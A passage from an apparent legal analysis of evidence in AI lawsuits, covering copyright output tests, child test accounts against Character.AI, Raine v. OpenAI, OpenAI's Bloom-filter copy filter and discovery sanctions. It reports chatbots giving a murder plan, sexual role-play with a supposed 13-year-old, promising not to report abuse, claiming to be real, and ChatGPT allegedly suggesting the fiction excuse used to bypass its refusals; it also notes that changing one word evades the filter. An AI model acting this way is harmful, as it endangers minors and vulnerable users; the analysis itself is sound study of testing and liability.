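The ruling makes it hard to build a defamation case from a lawyer's own prompts. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT about a client and gets a false accusation already knows it is false. The answer shows that ChatGPT can produce the accusation, but the client still needs someone who read and believed it.

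### Decisions since then

In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters's copyright win over Ross, a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges emphasized that it was not a generative AI case. The decision therefore gives little guidance on chatbot outputs.

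An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This fits the Munich court's view that the user is not solely responsible, but the adviser's opinion does not bind the judges.

Judge Stein had not yet ruled on summary judgment in the OpenAI copyright cases as of mid-November 2026. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news publishers have asked him not to find that training on their work is fair use. No published ruling in the Mosaic case appears to have weighed a prompted output.

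### When effort reduces an output's weight

If the plaintiff has to prove what a model contains, the effort spent prompting it should hardly matter. The Clearview passage in Exhibit J is an example. The Munich judges mentioned how simple the prompts were, but more complicated prompts would have shown just as well that the model contained a copy.

If the plaintiff has to prove what users receive, the kind of effort put into prompting matters more than the amount. Smith accepted the prompt "news photo" without knowing how often it produced a watermark, and rejected prompts copied from captions even though they made watermarks more likely. Under her approach, a prompt carries less weight if only a litigant would write it. A plaintiff can best answer that objection with a record of someone else writing the prompt.

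The publishers suing OpenAI could benefit from having more evidence of real use than Getty had. Getty had to infer what users did from a few online posts and a sample of 10,000 prompts, while the publishers have 20 million real conversations. OpenAI's expert found 24 copied passages in those conversations, and OpenAI can't call the prompts that produced them contrived, because its own customers wrote the prompts.

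Whether 24 is enough depends on what the law requires. Getty needed only one example of each watermark per version, and even a rare output can meet that standard. If one in 1,000 pictures had a watermark and UK users made 10,000 pictures, the chance of at least one watermark would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Chhabria instead asked whether copied text would meaningfully affect sales of the authors' books. The 24 passages would easily be enough if the law required only one copy, but they would probably fall far short of proving lost sales.

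Getting past a company's safeguards is the hardest kind of effort to assess. Chhabria credited Meta for training its models not to recite books, and Alsup credited Anthropic for its filters, but neither had to decide how much credit a company deserves when someone defeats its safeguards. Courts could reasonably ask how hard the safeguards are to defeat for a person who wants the text. Ahmed and colleagues' results would give OpenAI a good argument that its safeguards kept the Harry Potter book from ordinary users, but would give Google and xAI almost none, because their models produced text from the book without a jailbreak.

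Meta's position is different because anyone can download Llama and train it further. A user could remove restrictions that Meta added in training, and Meta could not prevent it. A future plaintiff could therefore argue that a court should give those restrictions less credit than filters on a company's own servers.

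## Chat logs and test accounts in personal injury cases

When a plaintiff says a chatbot injured someone, the main evidence is usually that person's own conversation with it. Nobody wrote those prompts for a lawsuit, so the company can't object, as OpenAI did to Exhibit J, that real customers don't write such things. How often the chatbot produces the output at issue also matters less. OpenAI can point out that only 24 of 20 million conversations contained copied news text, but parents who sue over their child's death need only that child's conversations.

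The company can still argue that the user was unusual or had steered the chatbot into answers it rarely gives. Lawyers and investigators therefore open their own accounts, often posing as children, to show that other users would get similar answers.

### Test accounts posing as children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots play characters such as fictional queens and therapists. He died by suicide in February 2024, and that October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In December, two Texas families sued the same defendants in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. They alleged that a chatbot told the boy that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online.

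Both complaints describe a test from August 2024. A tester opened an account with a birth date exactly 13 years earlier, then recorded the screen while talking for just under an hour to characters the app recommended. In one conversation, the tester typed 80 words and the chatbot wrote 4,135, much of it sexual role-play with the supposed child. According to Garcia, the app's filter blocked replies eight times during the test, but the role-play continued.

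The tester wrote less than 2% of the words in that conversation. The word count alone doesn't prove that the chatbot took the lead, because a single explicit request can be short, but the plaintiffs attached the transcript, so a court could check whether it did.

In November 2024, the Texas families' law firm ran tests with prompts that were much more leading. A tester posing as a high school student told a character called "Serial Killer" that he wanted to murder a rival, and it gave him a detailed plan. Another tester posed as a child abuser, and a "Psychotherapist" character assured him it would not report him. These results are good evidence that the app helped with requests it should have refused, but weaker evidence about what happens to a child who isn't looking for that kind of help.

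In a milder test, someone created a character, instructed it never to curse, and asked it for a list of curse words. It gave one immediately. In a new chat, it hesitated and then gave some. Two runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as low as 22%, because a character that fails 22% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time.

The families say that testing "repeatedly confirmed" the app's defects. To assess this claim about frequency, a court would need to know how many conversations the testers held and how many were harmless. Anthropic wanted the same kind of information from the music publishers in *Concord*.

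Testers could also check whether the company's fixes worked, which Sewell's conversations could not show. After Garcia sued, the app began telling users that the chatbot was not a real person and that they should treat everything it said as fiction. When a tester asked a chatbot about this disclaimer, it insisted that it was real.

### The 2025 ruling and the settlements

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had to take the allegations as true. Her account of the facts quotes Sewell's own conversations but doesn't mention the test accounts.

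Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, which can make a company liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was not careless. It applies only to products, and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, and characters designed with human mannerisms. Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect.

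In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between the app and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. For example, if a test account registered to a 13-year-old receives sexual messages, the result is evidence about both the age controls and the messages.

A paired test could show whether an app adjusts its answers for the user's age. The tester would open one account as a 13-year-old and another as a 30-year-old, send the same prompts many times from each, and compare the answers. If the answers were equally explicit, the app would not be adjusting them for age, and a court could reach that conclusion without deciding whether the messages themselves were a product.

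Other courts might not follow Conway. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, found that trial courts have reached inconsistent answers to that question.

Garcia's case settled before it reached a jury, so no court compared the test accounts with the company's own records. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that a filing on January 7, 2026 disclosed the settlement with all the defendants, who had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to the newspaper Dawn, the Florida filing called Garcia's settlement a "mediated settlement in principle". The parties did not disclose the terms and still needed the court's approval.

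Arbitration can also keep evidence from chat logs and test accounts out of court. Doe (2025), a mother suing Character.AI, told senators that the company had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100.

### Message counts and safety testing in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They had a fuller record than the Texas families, who said only the defendants held all their children's conversations.

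OpenAI has a moderation tool that estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm or other prohibited content. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents give these counts:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | 181 |
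| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | 23 |

ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret without reading them, because a chatbot that keeps recommending a suicide hotline mentions suicide every time. The trend in the flags is better evidence. The parents say that the tool flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. They also say that OpenAI advertises accuracy of up to 99.8%. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages. At the peak, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged about 650 messages a day, so the number of false flags per week would be about:

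650 × 7 × 0.002 ≈ 9

More than 20 flags a week is well above that. But the tool gave a score of 0% to a photograph that Adam uploaded shortly before his death and that his parents say made the danger obvious. OpenAI could argue that its software didn't detect the emergency, and the parents could answer that it should have, given the months of messages before the photograph.

The timing of the scores also matters. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time, which would mean the company had a warning while Adam was alive. If someone instead ran his saved messages through the tool after his death, the scores show only that OpenAI could have had that warning.

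The parents also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. They say Altman moved the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They cite press reports that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week. Even if a court accepts all of this, the parents still need to show that better testing would probably have found the relevant failure and led OpenAI to fix it.

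More time might not have helped if OpenAI had kept testing with single prompts, because GPT-4o could have kept getting perfect scores. The parents cite the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which they say suggests that OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5%. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

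### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that a full reading of the conversations showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The parents' counts and OpenAI's figure could all be accurate, because a chatbot can direct a user to help 100 times and still give dangerous answers at other times.

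OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company cited terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

Adam's parents give a different account of the bypass. They allege that ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking for a piece of fiction, and that when it later resisted a question, he said he was building a character and it answered. If the full log supports this, ChatGPT had already suggested the excuse he used to get past its safeguards.

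OpenAI's defence resembles its claim that the Times "hacked" its products. But because Adam was a customer and wasn't preparing evidence, OpenAI can't dismiss his conversations as something only a litigant would produce, though his conduct may affect who is responsible for the harm.

The terms of use matter more in personal injury cases than in the copyright case, because a user's breach may count as fault. But a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is also evidence that OpenAI expected some people to try.

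The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations, pointing out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a copyrighted book. They also cite a June 2025 hearing in the OpenAI copyright cases, where the company described training its models to refuse dangerous requests. But blocking known text is easier than recognizing a person in crisis, so OpenAI's success with copyrighted books doesn't prove that it could have reliably recognized a crisis.

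### Foreseeable misuse

US product law generally requires a maker to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. People stand on chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though it was made for sitting. In California, where the Raines sued, a maker that blames misuse normally has to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

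That standard is difficult for OpenAI to meet in *Raine*. OpenAI's terms and moderation tool both deal with self-harm, and saying that a question is for a story is one of the simplest ways around a refusal. A company would have a better argument if a user had needed thousands of attempts, like the 5,179 that Ahmed and colleagues needed with GPT-4.1.

Rare behaviour can also be foreseeable when a product has many users. If one user in 100,000 tries a particular workaround, a chatbot with 100 million users will have 1,000 who try it.

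If a maker is responsible for foreseeable misuse, it has to test more than polite, honest requests. A reasonable test would include very long conversations and users who lie about their age, rephrase a question after a refusal or claim to be writing fiction. Much of this is adversarial prompting, which OpenAI objects to when plaintiffs do it. The Texas families cite Anthropic's statements about red-teaming to argue that other developers already recognize the need for such testing.

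The rule doesn't require a company to prevent every misuse it can imagine. Plaintiffs usually must also show that a safer design was feasible. The Texas families propose limiting the app to adults, adding parental controls and giving clearer warnings. Some safeguards have drawbacks, since a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide, for example, would also turn away people looking for help.

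### The cases in late 2026

No published ruling appears to have decided whether the misuse defence works for a chatbot. *Raine v. OpenAI* was still pending in March 2026. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a murder and suicide, while similar state cases continued, according to the Daily Journal (2026). His decision concerned which court should hear the claims and did not cover misuse.

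On October 16, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents other plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI would struggle to argue that such a request was unforeseeable, because so many people ask chatbots about medicines.

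Sometimes the injured person never used the chatbot, and the important conversations are someone else's. In April, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Judge Harold Kahn of the California Superior Court ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). A test account could not have replaced those logs, because her claim depended on what he had been asking ChatGPT.

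### What a test account can establish

A test account can show that a failure is repeatable. If a stranger gets the same kind of answer with ordinary words, the company can't easily blame the victim's phrasing. The test is also evidence of what the company could have found. Someone posing as a 13-year-old got sexual messages from Character.AI in less than an hour, and an employee could have done the same before release.

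Evidence from test accounts can't establish that the chatbot caused a particular injury. For that, the families need the timing of the child's conversations, medical records and testimony from people who knew the child. OpenAI's evidence that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT makes causation harder to prove but doesn't rule it out, because a product can worsen an existing risk and need not be the only cause.

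The tested product may also differ from the one the victim used. Sewell died months before the August 2024 test, and Character.AI had changed its settings in July. According to the Texas families, reviewers complained that the app had been far more graphic before the change, so the test may understate what he could have seen. That inference is reasonable but weaker evidence than a test of the version he used.

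A new account also lacks months of earlier conversations. GPT-4o could store details about Adam and use them in later conversations. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and the parents' amended complaint quotes that post. An hour of safe answers on a new account is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT was safe for someone who had used it every day since autumn.

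A closer test would replay the victim's real conversation, with the same model version and stored memories, and stop just before a dangerous answer. An expert could then generate the next answer 1,000 times. If three of those answers were dangerous, the victim had been very unlucky, but if 600 were, the company would have trouble calling the original answer a freak result. The expert would probably need the company's help to run that model version.

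Test accounts may carry more weight when a government sues to stop a practice, because the government may not have to prove that the practice injured a particular child. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI's maker and founders in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*. In a case like that, a well-documented set of test accounts could be central evidence, provided the state also disclosed how many of the accounts showed no problems.

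## Companies' own tests as evidence against them and for them

A test account can show what a company could have found before it released a chatbot, while the company's own test records show what it found and when. Plaintiffs use these records to prove that a company knew about a problem, and companies use them to prove that they worked on it.

The hearsay rule makes it easier to use a company's tests against it than for it. Suppose an engineer reports that a model reproduced 30 of 1,000 passages. If a plaintiff offers the report against the company, Rule 801 treats it as the company's own statement, not hearsay, because writing it was part of the engineer's job. If the company offers the same report to show that copying is rare, it is hearsay, and the company needs an exception, such as the one for routine business records, or an expert who can defend the result.

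### How an internal test reaches the court

The process starts with a written request for documents. In February 2024, two months after it sued, the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing the extent to which its articles were in the training data or the models. According to the News Plaintiffs' July 2026 motion for sanctions, OpenAI let the plaintiffs search the training data on laptops in one room in San Francisco.

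A plaintiff can't ask for a test without knowing that it exists. The publishers say OpenAI first mentioned "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. Project Giraffe was OpenAI's work on regurgitation, which the publishers say began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched. By February 2025 the publishers were asking about individual Giraffe datasets, and OpenAI handed over some of them that June. Discovery can also reach much less formal records. Bloomberg Law reported that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal.

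Lawyers also question witnesses, because documents often don't show what a test measured. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a company chooses someone to testify on its behalf, and that person's answers bind the company. For Project Giraffe, OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco, an employee who had written some of its code. He testified in January 2026 after preparing for two to five hours, during which he spoke only to lawyers.

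Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, found this preparation inadequate. Monaco could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its filter, or say whether the filter contained Times articles. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. The two sides had agreed to another three and a half hours of questions. Wang put off deciding on penalties but warned that she might recommend treating some answers as admissions by OpenAI.

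A protective order usually limits who can read confidential documents and what they can do with them, so the public normally sees a test only when someone files it with the court or shows it at trial. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid* (2006), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the public has a presumptive right to see documents filed for summary judgment, but judges can still allow redactions. In the OpenAI copyright cases, redactions hide much of Monaco's second deposition, including the answers in dispute.

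### OpenAI's measures against copying

OpenAI describes its safeguards in its September 2026 brief against the authors. The safeguards work at different stages, so evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

The first is de-duplication, or removing repeated passages from the training data, since a model is most likely to memorize those. OpenAI says it had begun this by 2019, with GPT-2. For GPT-3 it also looked for near-copies, and for later models, passages that recur inside other texts, such as lines that many book reviews quote.

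During training, OpenAI also runs the model through the whole training set before repeating any excerpt. It uses two standard techniques to discourage the model from relying on the details of single examples. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps pulling the parameters toward zero.

After this initial training, OpenAI trains the model to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. The brief cites internal evaluations as proof that this was "enormously successful". Finally, as the model generates output, the filter checks it for the passages that OpenAI identified in internal tests.

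De-duplication and the training adjustments reduce what the model memorizes, while refusals and the filter only reduce what users receive. So even a perfect score on a refusal test would not be evidence that the model doesn't contain a book, as the Harry Potter experiment with Claude showed. The brief also doesn't give a success rate for the refusal training or the number of prompts. OpenAI objected when the Times reported its successes without the number of attempts, and the authors can make the same objection here.

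### How the filter works

OpenAI says it can't feasibly compare every output with hundreds of billions or trillions of words of training text. It uses a Bloom filter, which can check whether a passage is probably on a list without storing the text of the list.

A Bloom filter is a long row of positions that all start at 0. To add a passage, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position number, and sets those positions to 1. Each function always gives the same number for the same text. To check a new passage, the software computes its positions the same way and reports a match only if all of them are 1.

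Here is a tiny filter with 12 positions and two hash functions, to which someone has added passages A and B:

| Passage | Its positions | Added to the filter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 7 | Yes | Match |
| B | 5 and 11 | Yes | Match |
| C | 7 and 9 | No | No match, because position 9 is still 0 |
| D | 2 and 11 | No | Match, a false alarm |

The filter can't miss A or B, because adding them set their positions to 1 and nothing sets a position back to 0. D is a false positive because A set one of D's positions to 1 and B set the other.

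False alarms become rarer as the row gets longer. With n passages, m positions and k hash functions, the chance that a passage nobody added will match is about:

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

With ten positions per passage and seven hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is 0.8% per check. If the software checks every overlapping run of 50 words, a 500-word answer requires 451 checks, and an entirely original answer would set off at least one false alarm about 98% of the time. With 40 positions per passage and 28 hash functions, only about one such answer in 500,000 would. The filter would still need just five bytes per passage, compared with about 300 bytes to store 50 words of text. OpenAI's brief doesn't give the filter's actual settings.

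The filter is guaranteed to catch only exact copies of what OpenAI put in. If the model changes one word, the hash functions will almost certainly give different positions and the passage will get through, unless the software also looks for near-matches. The filter also can't catch a passage that OpenAI's tests never found, or the middle of an article if OpenAI added only the beginning. The latter may be a real limitation. When lawyers asked Monaco what was in the filter, he could identify only "the first few sentences" of something that is redacted.

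A Bloom filter could be useful evidence even though nobody can read the passages back out of it. A court could let an expert cut the publishers' articles into pieces of the right length and check each one against the filter. If a piece did not match, that would prove that OpenAI had not added that exact piece. A match would be strong evidence that it had, provided the false alarm rate was low enough for the number of checks.

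### What the list of passages proves

OpenAI's list of risky passages is evidence for both sides. It helps OpenAI because it shows that the company tested its models, and judges have given developers credit for safeguards, as Judge Alsup did for Anthropic's filters. OpenAI also says its measures show that it wanted its models to write new text, which is relevant to the purpose of the copying.

The publishers argue that a passage's presence on the list is evidence that the model had memorized it and that OpenAI knew. They also say OpenAI built tools to search its training data for their articles, then "pruned" the resulting datasets to keep the articles likely to be regurgitated. If so, OpenAI knew more about which Times articles its models could reproduce than the Times did when it prepared Exhibit J.

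The list is much better evidence of memorization than of wilful infringement. Even if OpenAI knew that a model could reproduce an article, it could have believed that training on the article was fair use and that regurgitation was a flaw to fix.

### The 2026 motion for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of hiding that it could search for their work and of deleting conversations it had a duty to keep. By their count, the request followed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, quoted its lead lawyer saying OpenAI had lied to the court.

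#### The search tools

In September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of conversations for specific content and would have to design one. That August, he estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks. He added that he had never processed so many with the tool OpenAI planned to use.

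The publishers say OpenAI had removed such details from 78 million conversations two years before, and that Project Giraffe had tools for searching training data and conversations for the publishers' content. They also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the outputs in Exhibit J.

Some of these statements could be true together. Finding 100 known outputs is a much smaller job than searching tens of billions of compressed conversations, and Monaco's August remark was about his own experience with one tool. His May statement is harder to reconcile with the publishers' account, because it covered conversations that OpenAI had already decompressed. By November 2025, OpenAI was telling Wang that it had offered to find relevant conversations by n-gram matching, which looks for shared runs of words. It may have built that tool between May and November. The testimony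 that might settle the question is redacted.

OpenAI also said in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025. But it was still opposing a request for those conversations in February 2026. If they were already available, OpenAI either didn't know or didn't mention it.

#### The deleted conversations

On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that keeping chats that users wanted to erase was an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting the logs anyway. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

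They also say OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs. Those logs could have shown how often API customers received copied articles, which the sample of ChatGPT conversations can't show.

In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the inspection machines. OpenAI says that a setup change the Times requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. Rerunning searches takes time and money, but losing the only copy of a conversation can make a fact impossible to prove.

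#### The penalties and OpenAI's answer

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. The jury would have to accept that finding, and OpenAI could not argue against it. The publishers also want their legal costs.

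Under Rule 37(e), a judge can order measures to repair the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. The judge can presume the lost evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The publishers also rely on Rule 37(b), which applies when a party disobeys a court order. Under that rule, a judge can treat disputed facts as proven without finding such intent.

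If OpenAI's deletions made the sample unrepresentative, it is reasonable to stop OpenAI from using it to show that copying is rare. A binding finding of "substantial and systematic" copying would fit the alleged harm less well. It would go much further, even though the experts found little copied text in the surviving conversations.

OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest document productions in American litigation. In public, it has accused the Times of wanting to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case, according to Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes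 AI copyright fight*.

Although the publishers don't accuse Microsoft of destroying anything, it filed its own response and warned of "spillover prejudice", according to MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because a jury required to accept that ChatGPT systematically copies articles might hold that against both companies.

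In July, Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for their briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Meta's red-team results

In personal injury and consumer protection cases, the most damaging internal tests may be safety tests. In early 2026, Meta's internal red-team results on its chatbots and minors reportedly surfaced in New Mexico's lawsuit accusing the company of failing to protect children.

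The failure rate from such a test is easy to mistake for the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a red team poses as children and sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts designed to draw it into sexual role-play, and it goes along with 600, a failure rate of 60%. If one in 10,000 of children's actual conversations resembles the test prompts, the chatbot would fail in about six of every 100,000. With ten million conversations with children a day, that would still be 600 daily failures. A state could fairly emphasize those 600 failures, and the company could fairly reply that the 60% came from prompts its testers wrote to cause failures.

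What the company did with the result also matters. A test of an unreleased version is evidence that the company's safety process worked if it held that version back, but evidence that it knew of the danger if it released that version unchanged. A court would therefore need the date of the test, the version tested and the release decision as well as the percentage.

### Tests run for lawyers

Attorney-client privilege lets companies keep some discussion of their tests out of a case, but it covers only what they and their lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts. If an engineer's ordinary work shows that a model reproduced 300 passages, telling a lawyer doesn't make that number secret. The plaintiff can't read the message to the lawyer but can still ask the engineer what the test found.

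Work product protection covers more, because it can apply to the test itself, but it depends on why the company ran the test. In *United States v. Adlman* (1998), the same appeals court that decided *Lugosch* held that a document gets no protection if the company would have created it in essentially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. So a routine safety test shouldn't be protected just because a lawyer ordered it or was copied on the results.

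Monaco testified that members of OpenAI's legal team worked on Project Giraffe, but OpenAI used the project's tests to fill a filter in a commercial product. It would have needed them for that purpose even if nobody had threatened to sue, so they should be hard to protect. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for a test that its lawyers ordered after December 2023 to estimate how much the Times could win.

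The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI either produce evaluations from after the lawsuit began or list them in a privilege log, which describes each document a party withholds and why. The court refused, though the publishers may ask again. For now, OpenAI apparently doesn't have to disclose even how many of these evaluations exist.

### When a company gives up the protection

A company can lose privilege by relying on the advice it keeps secret. In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had done this with its lawyers' messages about two training datasets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI built the datasets from books an employee downloaded from Library Genesis in 2018, and deleted the datasets in 2022. It first told the authors that it had deleted them because it no longer used them, then said its reasons were privileged. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Stein said this was "not a good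 look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

Stein nevertheless restored the privilege on February 6. He reasoned that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up privilege by writing it. Wang had also held that OpenAI put its good faith at issue when it denied infringing wilfully. Stein disagreed, because the authors have to prove wilfulness and a defendant can deny it without making a claim about its own beliefs.

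In return for this protection, OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was legal. A successful good-faith defence can reduce damages to $200 per work, or $42,400 for the authors' 212 books, compared with up to $150,000 per work, or $31.8 million, for wilful infringement. OpenAI can still present facts that suggest it didn't infringe wilfully, but its employees can't testify that they thought they were acting lawfully without risking the privilege.

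The ruling concerned lawyers' messages, not tests, but its reasoning suggests how far a company can cite its own evaluations. OpenAI can probably report that its refusal training worked without having to disclose legal advice, because an engineering result isn't advice. But if an executive testified that the company thought its models were lawful because lawyers had reviewed the tests, the authors could ask to see what the lawyers said.

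A company that cites only some of its protected tests risks waiving protection for the others, the same risk the plaintiffs in *Tremblay* and *Concord* faced over their failed prompts. If a company's lawyers order ten evaluations and the company cites the two best, the plaintiff would have a strong argument under Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence for seeing the other eight. The novelists in *Tremblay* were allowed to withhold their failed prompts because the judge treated the prompts as lawyers' opinions, but a standard evaluation that engineers run on every model contains much less of a lawyer's thinking.

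Companies can't easily run tests that they can both keep secret and use as favourable evidence. A company can more easily withhold a test it runs because of a lawsuit, but judges are less likely to accept that test as a routine business record. Good results are more convincing if they come from a test the company runs on every model, but such a test is harder to withhold.

### Fixes made after the harm

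A company that repairs a product after someone is hurt might worry that the repair will be used as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning if that measure would have made the injury less likely. For example, Character.AI added a disclaimer to its app after Megan Garcia sued. At a federal trial, she could not have used that disclaimer to prove that the app should have carried one earlier.

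Despite the rule, a court may admit the fix to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. If Character.AI had claimed that it could not have added a disclaimer, Garcia could have answered that it later did. The rule also covers only fixes made after the harm, so it doesn't exclude evidence of a safeguard added in July from a case about a child harmed that August.

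State courts can have different rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California, so they may be able to use its later safety changes as evidence that ChatGPT was defective, though not that OpenAI was negligent.

In the copyright cases, Rule 407 could matter if the publishers used later improvements to the filter as proof that OpenAI was previously at fault. But OpenAI relies on its safeguards in its defence, and says in its brief that it kept improving its refusal training throughout 2023 and 2024. It would have trouble citing those improvements while preventing the publishers from asking why it needed them.

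Rule 407 usually excludes evidence of a fix but not of the investigation behind it. Many federal courts have admitted tests and reports made after an accident, because a report doesn't by itself make a product safer. If a company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous answers in long conversations and then adds a safeguard, the jury may see the test report but not hear about the safeguard.

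## What product-safety litigation shows about the incentive to test

Economists and law professors have studied for decades whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies test their products more or less. The makers of cars, cigarettes and chemicals have left long records of their decisions about testing.

### When liability makes a company test

Suppose a company can test a new product for $500,000. The product has a 20% chance of a dangerous defect, which the test would certainly find. Repairing the defect before sale would cost $4 million, and leaving it in would cause $10 million of harm.

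If the company has to pay for all the harm, its expected cost with a test is:

$0.5 million + 0.2 × $4 million = $1.3 million

Without a test, it is:

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

So the company tests. It could also skip the test and make the repair just in case, but that would cost $4 million. Testing is the cheapest choice for society too, because the company bears every cost in the example.

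Now suppose the company has to pay only for defects it knew about. If it tests, it still expects to spend $1.3 million. If it doesn't, it pays nothing, so it has no reason to test, and its customers can expect $2 million of harm.

A legal duty to test changes this result. If courts hold a company responsible for any defect that a reasonable test would have found, staying ignorant no longer saves it money:

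| The company pays for | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| Harm from known defects only | $1.3 million | Nothing |
| Harm from defects it knew about or should have found | $1.3 million | $2 million |

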